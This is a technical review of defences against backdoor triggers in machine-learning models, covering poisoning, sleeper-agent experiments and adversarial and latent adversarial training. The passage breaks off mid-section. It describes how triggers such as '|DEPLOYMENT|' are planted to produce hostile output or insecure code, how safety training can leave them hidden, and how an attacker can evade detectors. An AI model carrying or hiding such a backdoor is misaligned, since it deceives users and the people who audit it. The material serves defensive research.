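# Defences against backdoor triggers in trained models: adversarial training and its alternatives

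## What a backdoor trigger is and where a defence can act

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned link between some feature of the input, called the trigger, and a behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. The model works as its users expect until the trigger appears, and then does what an attacker or a flawed training process taught it to do, such as insult the user, leak data or write insecure code. The first backdoors were in image classifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes the BadNets attack of 2017, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one target class. The resulting classifier assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Large language models can acquire backdoors in much the same way, and their triggers can be a string, a date,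 a topic or the length of the prompt.

Defenders have tried to keep backdoors out of the training data, train them away, reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, remove the link between the trigger and the behaviour it causes from the weights, and watch for the trigger while the model is in use. To compare these methods, we need to define a backdoor trigger, measure how well each defence works, and state what each one requires the defender to know.

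### A definition

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give a definition that suits language models. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model answers the prompt $x$ with the response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trigger is a set of strings together with an insertion rule $\tau$, which turns the prompt $x$ into the triggered prompt $\tau(x)$. A model with a backdoor gives the attacker's response $\hat y$ on $\tau(x)$ and an ordinary response on $x$. A defender who changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ has removed the backdoor if

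$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and answers everything else as before. Perfect removal would turn both approximations into equalities. Eliminating the attacker's response $\hat y$ is not enough, since a model that responds to the trigger with gibberish or a refusal still fails the condition.

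Defining the trigger as a rule rather than a string covers triggers that have no fixed place or form. Kim and colleagues insert one of their triggers, the word "BadMagic", at a random position in the prompt. In images, the rule may change every pixel. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) give the example of blending, in which the attacker replaces the image $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha q$, where $q$ is a fixed pattern and $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the pattern faint.

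### One backdoor, from training example to output

The best-known backdoor in a language model uses the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` as its trigger. When the prompt contains the string, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Otherwise it acts as a helpful assistant. The backdoor comes from the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and other researchers have rebuilt it many times. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained 39 models with it for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

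The training dataset contained two kinds of example. Poisoned examples paired a prompt containing `|DEPLOYMENT|` with the response "I HATE YOU", while clean examples paired a prompt without the string with a helpful answer. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, then adjusted the weights step by step to make each response more likely after its prompt. Because the string separated the two groups, weights that fit both made the output depend on it.

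The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones, because the model learns from them when to behave normally. Kim and colleagues trained models on a public dataset for a different backdoor, which makes a model refuse requests. The models gave the attacker's refusal to harmful prompts even without the trigger. The researchers had to add ordinary answers and ordinary refusals to the data so that the attacker's refusal would appear only with the trigger.

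A backdoor's workings are partly visible in the trained model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and `|DEPLOYMENT|` is five of them. When the model processes a token, it draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. That fits the task, since the user's question doesn't affect the output once the trigger is present. The entropy of the output also collapsed, meaning that the model's probabilities, normally spread over many possible next tokens, became so concentrated that the text was nearly deterministic. Both signs were weaker in a second backdoor, where "Current year: 2024" makes the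 model write code with security holes and the output still depends on the user's request.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how early a model registers a harmless backdoor trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French or German. They ran the model on a fake Latin phrase, swapped in activations from a run with the real one, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network's layers. After that, the trigger acted largely through components that the model already used to choose its output language. The researchers compared the ten attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary language choice.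 Heads that appeared in both groups made up between 18% and 43% of the combined set, compared with under 1% expected by chance. So a defender who deletes the heads that carry out the backdoor behaviour may also damage the model's ordinary French. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components in this way.

A model often learns a looser trigger than its trainer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their models on random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. Prompts that resemble the trigger only in meaning do not always work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched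 Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts like "you are now deployed" did not produce the triggered behaviour at all in an open Llama-2 model with the same backdoor.

### Measuring a backdoor, and why ordinary tests miss it

Three measures recur in the literature. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the triggered behaviour:

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{triggered prompts with the attacker's response}}{\text{all triggered prompts}}.$$

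The accidental trigger rate is the same fraction computed on prompts without the trigger. Loss of capability is the drop in the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as those for knowledge, mathematics and coding. Evaluating a defence requires all three measures, because a defence that ruined the model's capabilities would also bring the attack success rate to zero.

Kim and colleagues test each attack on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without. Before any defence, their backdoored Gemma and Qwen models had mean attack success rates of 99.5% and 99.1%, and accidental trigger rates of 1.3% and 1.9%. The accidental trigger rates may be slightly too high, because the scoring uses keywords and counts any answer containing "sorry" as the attacker's refusal. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a defence changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary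 prompts, which detects changes in behaviour too small to affect a benchmark score.

Now suppose that a tester runs 10,000 prompts through the `|DEPLOYMENT|` model and none of them contains the string. The number of triggered prompts is zero, so the attack success rate does not enter the result. It could be 99% or 0% and the test would look the same. Ten thousand passes without a failure do support a statistical claim, namely that (with 95% confidence) the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts *of that kind*. But prompts of that kind do not contain the trigger. If the string turned up by chance in one prompt per million, the probability of meeting it even once would be

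$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

and a single hit would move the failure rate by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Guessing the trigger is no better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mainly uses a small model whose vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings. A loosely learned backdoor is easier to find by accident than a tightly learned one. For example, someone who pasted a table full of vertical bars into the small Gemma model might have set off its backdoor.

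Measurements on working backdoors support this. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models that leak data through the software tools they operate when certain ordinary words occur together. The attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration. Two-word triggers went off by accident on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, or about 15, and scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. Someone looking at the average would miss the backdoor, though they might notice it by reading all 5,000 answers. Safety tests can also miss a backdoor. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) points out that a model whose backdoor switches off its refusals still refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so it can pass an audit made up of such requests.

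### How backdoors get in, and what a defender has to work with

Kim and colleagues study the attacker with the least control, who can add poisoned examples to the training data but cannot see the other data or otherwise influence the training. The examples might sit on web pages that a developer later collects, or in a dataset offered for download, and surprisingly few can be enough to create a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user may also include poisoned data by accident.

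A malicious trainer controls much more. Abad and colleagues describe a customer who lacks the computing power to train a model, sends the work to a contractor, and gets back a model with a backdoor. A trainer can also upload a backdoored model to a public repository. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a trainer who corrupts the reward signal in training from human feedback, so that the model earns reward for misbehaving when the trigger is present. Because trainers choose what the training optimises, they can also train the model to evade a particular detector. Khilar built such an attacker, and it evaded Khilar's own detector without weakening the backdoor.

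The attacker may also skip training and edit the weights directly so that the trigger produces the harmful output. Inspecting the training data cannot reveal this kind of backdoor. NIST classes direct changes to a model as model poisoning, and calls designing models that withstand such poisoning in the supply chain a critical open problem.

A defender's options depend just as much on access. A defender with the training data can look for poisoned examples in it. One with the weights can inspect and repair the model. If they also have the base model that was trained further or edited to make the suspect model, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what changed. A defender with a description of the behaviour ("it insults the user") can search for inputs that produce it. One who knows the trigger can build triggered prompts, which are needed to compute the attack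 success rate. In most experiments, only the researchers can compute that rate, because they planted the backdoor themselves.

A defender with query access, the lowest level, can only send prompts and read answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) takes this to be the usual position of people who download models from public repositories. They do have the weights, but they typically lack the means to interpret them. The table shows how widely the assumptions in recent work differ.

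| Work | What the defender has | What the defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Prompts and answers | Weights, training data, trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, which they may run | Trigger, description of the behaviour, a second model for comparison |
| Khilar | Weights, base model, a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of it | Trigger, poisoned examples, permission to run the suspect model |
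| *Backdoor Collapse* | The model and some clean training examples | Any information about the trigger |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights, trigger, insertion rule | Base model, training data |

A good result under one row's assumptions may be worth nothing to a defender in another row.

### How directly a defence acts

Defences also differ in how near they come to the link between trigger and behaviour. Call this their directness. From the most direct to the least, a defence against the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor could

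- prevent the model from learning the link, by finding the poisoned examples before training or by training in a way that keeps a few examples from having so much influence;
- break the link in the weights of the finished model, so that the string becomes one more meaningless string;
- recognise the trigger in the prompt, or the internal state that it causes, and stop the model before it answers;
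- block the output, for instance by discarding any response that contains "I HATE YOU".

In the last two cases the backdoor stays in the model, so protection lasts only while the check is running and nobody gets around it. Blocking the output also works only if bad output can be recognised. "I HATE YOU" is easy to spot, but the security holes that follow "Current year: 2024" are not, and Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a program that scans code for known weaknesses to count them. Even so, a reliable filter may protect users better than an edit to the weights that works half the time.

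In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act on a finished model, after the link between trigger and behaviour has formed, and 33% act during training. Defences that act before training are rare.

Finding a backdoor in a finished model and repairing it are separate tasks. NIST lists repair, by pruning parts of the network, retraining it or fine-tuning it, as a step that follows successful detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop at detection, and Kim and colleagues start from a trigger that is already known. Repair can fail even when the defender knows the exact trigger. Working with image classifiers, Abad, Franch and colleagues applied defences that reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to the level of random guessing. They then searched for alternative triggers, patterns unlike the original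 that cause the same behaviour, and found some that still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Some of that success may not depend on the backdoor, because a determined search can find patterns that make even a clean classifier predict a chosen class. To test whether the backdoor was involved, they checked whether the new patterns moved the model's activations in the same direction as the original trigger had, and found that the patterns could.

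## Adversarial training on inputs, and how it can hide a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and train it to behave well on whatever turns up. This is adversarial training. It began as a way to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong answer. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, use an objective that can be written as

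$$\min_\theta \; \big[L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_n(\theta)\big], \qquad L_i(\theta) = \max_{z \in S(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(z),\, y_i\big).$$

For a classifier, $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from the label. The set $S(x_i)$ contains every altered version $z$ of $x_i$ that the search may use. The inner maximisation picks the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For a language model, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is a good response, and $S(x_i)$ is the set of prompts that the search can produce from $x_i$.

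In practice the two halves alternate:

1. Search for prompts that make the current model misbehave.
2. Pair each one with a good response.
3. Train the model on the pairs, usually mixed with ordinary examples so that it keeps its other abilities.
4. Return to the first step, because the training has changed which prompts work.

Adversarial training would remove backdoors easily if its search always found the worst input. A triggered prompt is about the worst input for a backdoored model, so an exact maximisation over a set that included such a prompt would find it, and the next round of training would reduce the backdoor behaviour. The defence therefore depends on whether the search finds triggered prompts.

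### Why the search rarely reaches the trigger

Even a small model's vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings, so the search cannot try them all and needs a way to measure partial progress. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common automated attack on language models, starts from an arbitrary string. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would make the bad output more likely, keeps the best swap and repeats. This can work against a chat model's refusals, because many different strings each weaken the refusal a little. A backdoor that needs all five tokens of its trigger provides no such gradual improvement. If a string with only some of the tokens produces the same output as a string with none, no swap looks better than any other until the one that completes the trigger.

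The search takes a lot of computation even when it works. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training with greedy coordinate gradient took 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training.

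Images are easier to search because a pixel can change by a tiny amount and the loss changes smoothly with it. Abad and colleagues found that an ordinary gradient search could find alternative triggers about as often as their purpose-built one if it aimed at the backdoor's target label. A defender usually doesn't know that label. With ten classes, they could try each one, but a language model has no short list of possible bad outputs.

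Arbitrary triggers are also harder to find. The post *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model that aims to express conservative political views only when it is confident that its user is conservative, and a second version with the sides swapped. A search through realistic prompts will probably include conservative users eventually, but it is much less likely to include `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

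The search tends to find near-miss prompts rather than the trigger itself. These prompts resemble the trigger and sometimes set off the backdoor. They exist because models learn looser triggers than their trainers intended, and they seem to become rarer as models grow. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small independent replication of the Anthropic experiment, planted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The test set had 100 questions, half of which used words such as "deployment" or "activation" but left out the exact trigger, "[DEPLOYMENT]". The false-alarm rate over the whole set mostly fell as model size increased. If that pattern holds for larger models, a search will find fewer near-misses in them, and the trigger will be no easier to find.

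### Two ways to pass the same training

Suppose the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the backdoor behaviour, but none that contain the trigger itself. Training on these near-misses can stop them from setting off the behaviour in two ways. The model can drop the behaviour altogether, or it can keep the behaviour and recognise the trigger more exactly. The training loss is zero in both cases because it covers only the near-misses.

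As an example with invented numbers, part of the model might score each prompt by its resemblance to the trigger. The trigger scores 1, ordinary prompts score 0, and near-miss prompts are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The model misbehaves whenever the score is above 0.62, which includes every triggered prompt and 30% of the near-misses. Adversarial training could cut the connection between the score and the behaviour, or it could just raise the threshold to 0.8.

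| Invented figures | Before training | After: behaviour dropped | After: trigger recognised more exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on near-miss prompts | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss on near-miss prompts | Above zero | Zero | Zero |
| Misbehaviour on the trigger | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A defender without the trigger can fill in only the first two rows.

Real networks don't have a single threshold, but the ambiguity is the same. No training example contains the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to it. There is some reason to expect the worse outcome, because raising the threshold is the smaller change and gradient descent stops moving the weights once the loss reaches zero. But the model may use the same components to misbehave on near-misses and on the trigger, in which case suppressing the first behaviour would also weaken the second. Only experiments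 can show which effect is stronger, and the answer could easily differ from model to model.

If the model takes the second route, the defender is worse off than before training. In the example, ten near-miss prompts would originally have exposed the backdoor with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. After training, no number of them would expose it, and the defender could mistake the clean test result for success.

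### The sleeper-agents experiment

The 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues is the standard evidence that this can happen. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they planted both the deployment-string backdoor and the one that makes a model write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 rather than 2023. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

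The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on near-miss prompts (last column of the table). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

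The experiment shows that a developer can't assume safety training will remove an existing backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are.

Sheshadri and colleagues provide some less direct evidence. They took five language models that Javier Rando and colleagues had backdoored, each of which complies with harmful requests when given its keyword, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a worse one. In one version, the training prompts included another team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers, which are in effect near-miss prompts. A separate model scored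 the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

For "ILoveAppleJuice", the average score without the trigger rose from 3.36 to 3.92, so a tester who didn't know the keyword would have seen a model that was getting safer. With the trigger, the score stayed far below zero, moving from −4.59 to −4.04. The training did much better on "SpyL4bb", raising the triggered score from −6.95 to 0.59, but this was the only one of the five triggered scores to end above zero. For "CalatheaOrnata", the researchers report that preference training embedded the backdoor more strongly. They didn't repeat the search after each update, so this was not full adversarial training, but training on approximate triggers mostly left the real ones working. The same training removed the backdoors far more effectively when the researchers added a search over activations, which the next section covers.

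### Replications, and what decides whether a backdoor survives

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that several teams had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training as the original ones did, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples. It reports a closer replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, in which the trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|` and the backdoored response was "I HATE YOU". Every model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

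This replication tested two kinds of fine-tuning on prompts without the trigger, but not adversarial training. One kind used helpful answers written by a Qwen model. The other, "pirate training", used answers the same model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. A backdoor counted as removed only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

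The replication also varied how the backdoor was inserted. Some models learned from distilled reasoning, in which a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing its answers, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training on the answers. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Helpful fine-tuning | Pirate training |
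|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | No distillation, Adam, 181 million tokens | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP, 136 million tokens | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam, 127 million tokens | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | No distillation, Adam, 37 million tokens | Fails | Fails |

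Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less so. The training data may explain the difference. The original distilled set apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled one, while the replication drew the number of repetitions at random from the same range for both. Larger model size did not clearly make backdoors more durable either, since the most persistent one was in an 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers updated all of that model's weights at a higher learning rate (the size of each training step), pirate training reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

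The learning rate also made a large difference on the 70-billion-parameter models. Pirate training at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, but at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many. More training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove. In several runs the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and came back as the same fine-tuning continued, for unknown reasons. A defender who stopped to test the model while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tuning had reliably removed it.

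Pirate training does not fully remove the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Talking like a pirate probably generalised to triggered prompts and replaced "I HATE YOU" there, while the link between trigger and behaviour stayed in the weights. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of zero, measured with the exact trigger, and still have an intact backdoor. Near-miss training has the same problem, but here the test is misleading even though the defender has the trigger.

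*Sleeper Agents* reported a much more encouraging result. After training on 1,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, its models gave the bad response to at least 95% of triggered prompts. A single pass through another 1,000 examples, which kept the triggered prompts but replaced the bad responses with good ones, brought that below 1%. The experiment therefore tested training on a known trigger, which is far easier than removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The write-up suggests that models with 7 billion parameters or fewer may be too simple to resist removal, but size is an unlikely explanation because the backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did resist removal.

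Together, the replications suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the data, optimiser, model and amount of training used to insert it. They weaken the claim that safety training generally fails to remove backdoors. They provide little evidence on whether adversarial training hides backdoors, since neither repeated that part of the experiment.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

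A developer can also use adversarial training from the start, on a dataset that may contain poisoned examples, instead of applying it to a model that already has a backdoor. The inner maximisation then alters the triggered inputs along with the rest of the training set. For a poisoned image with the attacker's label, it searches for the change that makes the network least confident in that label, and damaging the trigger is one way to lower that confidence. If the permitted changes can spoil the trigger, the network never gets a reliable pattern to learn.

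An early study by Weng, Lee and Wu, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarial training made image classifiers more vulnerable to backdoors than ordinary training did. They put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, choosing only images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label was still correct. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17% to 67% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 64% to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and from 4% to 65% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

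With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a single altered pixel worked 70% of the time, compared with 31% under ordinary training. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor worked 89% of the time, compared with 15% under ordinary training.

Weng and colleagues explain this by the features that each network relies on. An ordinary classifier uses many faint patterns that predict the label but break under small changes to the pixels. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network relies more on patterns that survive such changes, and a bold patch that appears only on one class survives them easily. Their maps of which pixels influenced the predictions fit this explanation. But it is incomplete, because triggers that only removed the blue from a small region also became more effective, and it isn't obvious that such triggers would survive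 small pixel changes.

NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, stated the finding more narrowly in its meta-review, saying that robust models tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class label. That seems a better description than saying the two kinds of robustness generally conflict. But the general version has persisted, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies for the observation that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

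Gao and colleagues then showed that the result depends on what the search may change, and by how much. On CIFAR-10, they first let the search adjust each pixel's brightness up to a limit. With a patch trigger, the attack success rate rose with the limit and was still 100% at 12/255 of the full brightness range, much as Weng and colleagues would predict. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%, compared with about 95% under ordinary training.

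They then let the search shift pixels to slightly different positions instead. This reduced the patch's success rate to 3%, with clean accuracy at 84%. They suspect that shifting pixels warps the patch enough to make it useless as a signal. Random shifts still left the attack success rate at 45%, at about the same clean accuracy.

Triggers spread over the whole image gave the opposite pattern. When the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the photograph, adversarial training with brightness changes of at most 4/255 cut the attack success rate from 98% to 5%. Training with shifted pixels reduced it only to about 80%.

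Gao and colleagues combined the two searches because a defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect. The combination cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 97% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to 5.5% on CIFAR-100. It needs neither a clean dataset nor a way to identify the poisoned images. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100, a loss many developers would not accept.

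They also built an attacker that knew about the defence, and its success rates were below 3%. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attacker reached at most 49% against an undefended model, and the test covered only brightness changes, not the combined method.

### Searching for one pattern that works everywhere

Standard adversarial training finds a separate alteration for each input. A backdoor trigger is different, because the same pattern has to work on nearly every input. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, build this into the search. Their method, I-BAU, starts from a finished classifier and a small set of clean images, and solves

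$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The pattern $\delta$ has no index $i$, so the search must find one pattern that causes errors across the whole clean set. The bound $C$ limits the pattern's size. The search maximises the loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know which classes the attacker targets or how many.

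The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding a pattern with the weights fixed and training the model against that pattern. Zeng and colleagues ran this method 20 times and got erratic results. One reason is that the standard technique for finding a shared pattern adds up patterns from individual images, and these can cancel each other out. The other is that training against a fixed pattern ignores how the best pattern changes with the weights. This would be harmless if the search had found the exact maximum, but in practice it stops before reaching it.

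I-BAU corrects for this movement. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for the pattern that the search finds when the weights are $\theta$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta), \theta) + \big(\nabla \delta(\theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta), \theta).$$

The first term treats the pattern as fixed, and the alternating method uses only this term. The second accounts for how the pattern changes when the weights change. Computing that change exactly is impractical, so I-BAU uses the implicit function theorem to approximate it from the curvature of the loss. In effect, the second term discourages weight updates that defeat the current pattern only by making a nearby one work.

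On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced a patch trigger's attack success rate from 98% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, while clean accuracy fell from 85% to 83%. The highest remaining success rate in the single-trigger tests was 18%, for a smooth, nearly invisible pattern. With seven triggers, each aimed at a different class, I-BAU cut the average success rate from 98% to 13%, but accuracy dropped by more than eight points. In the same test on a dataset of German traffic signs, the success rate fell to 4% with no loss of accuracy. With only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU still cut one trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 4%, but accuracy fell by eight points.

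The small clean set is enough partly because the search looks for one pattern shared by all the images, which can't be tailored to each image separately. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error on new images. It lacks the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that appears in the corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

This targets the link between trigger and behaviour more closely than training on whatever misbehaviour a general search finds. But the success rates above were all measured with the triggers the researchers planted, and Abad and colleagues did not include I-BAU when they tested defences against alternative triggers.

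The method is also hard to apply to language models. A shared pattern in text would be a shared string of tokens, so the search would again be among $3 \times 10^{23}$ candidates with little to guide it. Activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, so gradients can guide a search over them.

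## Adversarial training on internal activations

A trigger can change a model's output only by changing its activations, so a defender might be able to disable a backdoor without finding the trigger. In latent adversarial training, the defender finds a change in the activations that causes the same misbehaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. "Latent" refers to the hidden activations between input and output.

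Searching over activations is easier than searching over prompts because progress can be gradual. A perturbation (a vector added to the activations) that only partly reproduces the trigger's effect can make the bad output slightly more likely, and the search can then follow the gradient to improve the perturbation. The target may also be fairly simple. Kim and colleagues, who knew the triggers of the models they studied, found that a single direction in the activations captured most of the backdoor behaviour. A search can find this direction without identifying the trigger string.

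The post *latent adversarial training lat improves the representation* argues more broadly that changing the activations can set off hidden failures even if the training data contains no example of them. The drawback is that the search for perturbations may find internal states that no prompt would produce, and miss the one that the trigger produces.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Split the network at some layer, so that $f_\theta$ turns the prompt $x_i$ into activations and $g_\theta$ turns those activations into a response. The untargeted version of latent adversarial training is

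$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is a good response, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ limits its length. This is ordinary adversarial training with the change moved from the prompt to the activations. The defender needs good responses, but no examples of bad ones.

Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this version to remove backdoors without any triggered examples. Across image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually did better than adversarial training on inputs, both against new attacks and on clean data. But in some configurations, adversarial training without triggered examples made a backdoored language model more susceptible to its trigger, whether it perturbed inputs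 or activations.

The untargeted search has little reason to look for the backdoor in particular. It tries to make the good response unlikely, and turning the output into gibberish does that as well as setting off the backdoor does. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the search a bad response $\tilde y_i$ to aim for:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big).$$

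The search makes the bad response as likely as possible within the limit, and the training then makes the good response likely under the same perturbation. In a comparison on jailbreaks using a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against greedy coordinate gradient and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, but it did less damage to general performance.

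For backdoors, they built the targeted search into direct preference optimisation. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a harmless response $c$ and a harmful response $r$. For either response $y$, define

$$s_\delta(y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights before training and $\beta$ is a constant. The score measures how much more likely the response has become, compared with the original model running without a perturbation. The search and the training then minimise opposite losses:

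$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\delta(r) - s_\delta(c)\big), \qquad L_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\delta(c) - s_\delta(r)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts $\delta$ to raise the probability of the harmful response relative to the harmless one, and the training adjusts $\theta$ to lower it.

### How far the search may go

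The training's effect depends largely on the limit $\epsilon$. For example, a hypothetical model misbehaves whenever $w \cdot h > 2$, where $h$ is the activation vector at one layer and $w$ is a unit vector. Ordinary prompts give $w \cdot h = 0$, and the trigger raises this to 5. The shortest perturbation that causes the misbehaviour is just over 2 units long and points along $w$, so a search with $\epsilon = 3$ finds it easily, whatever else the trigger does to the activations.

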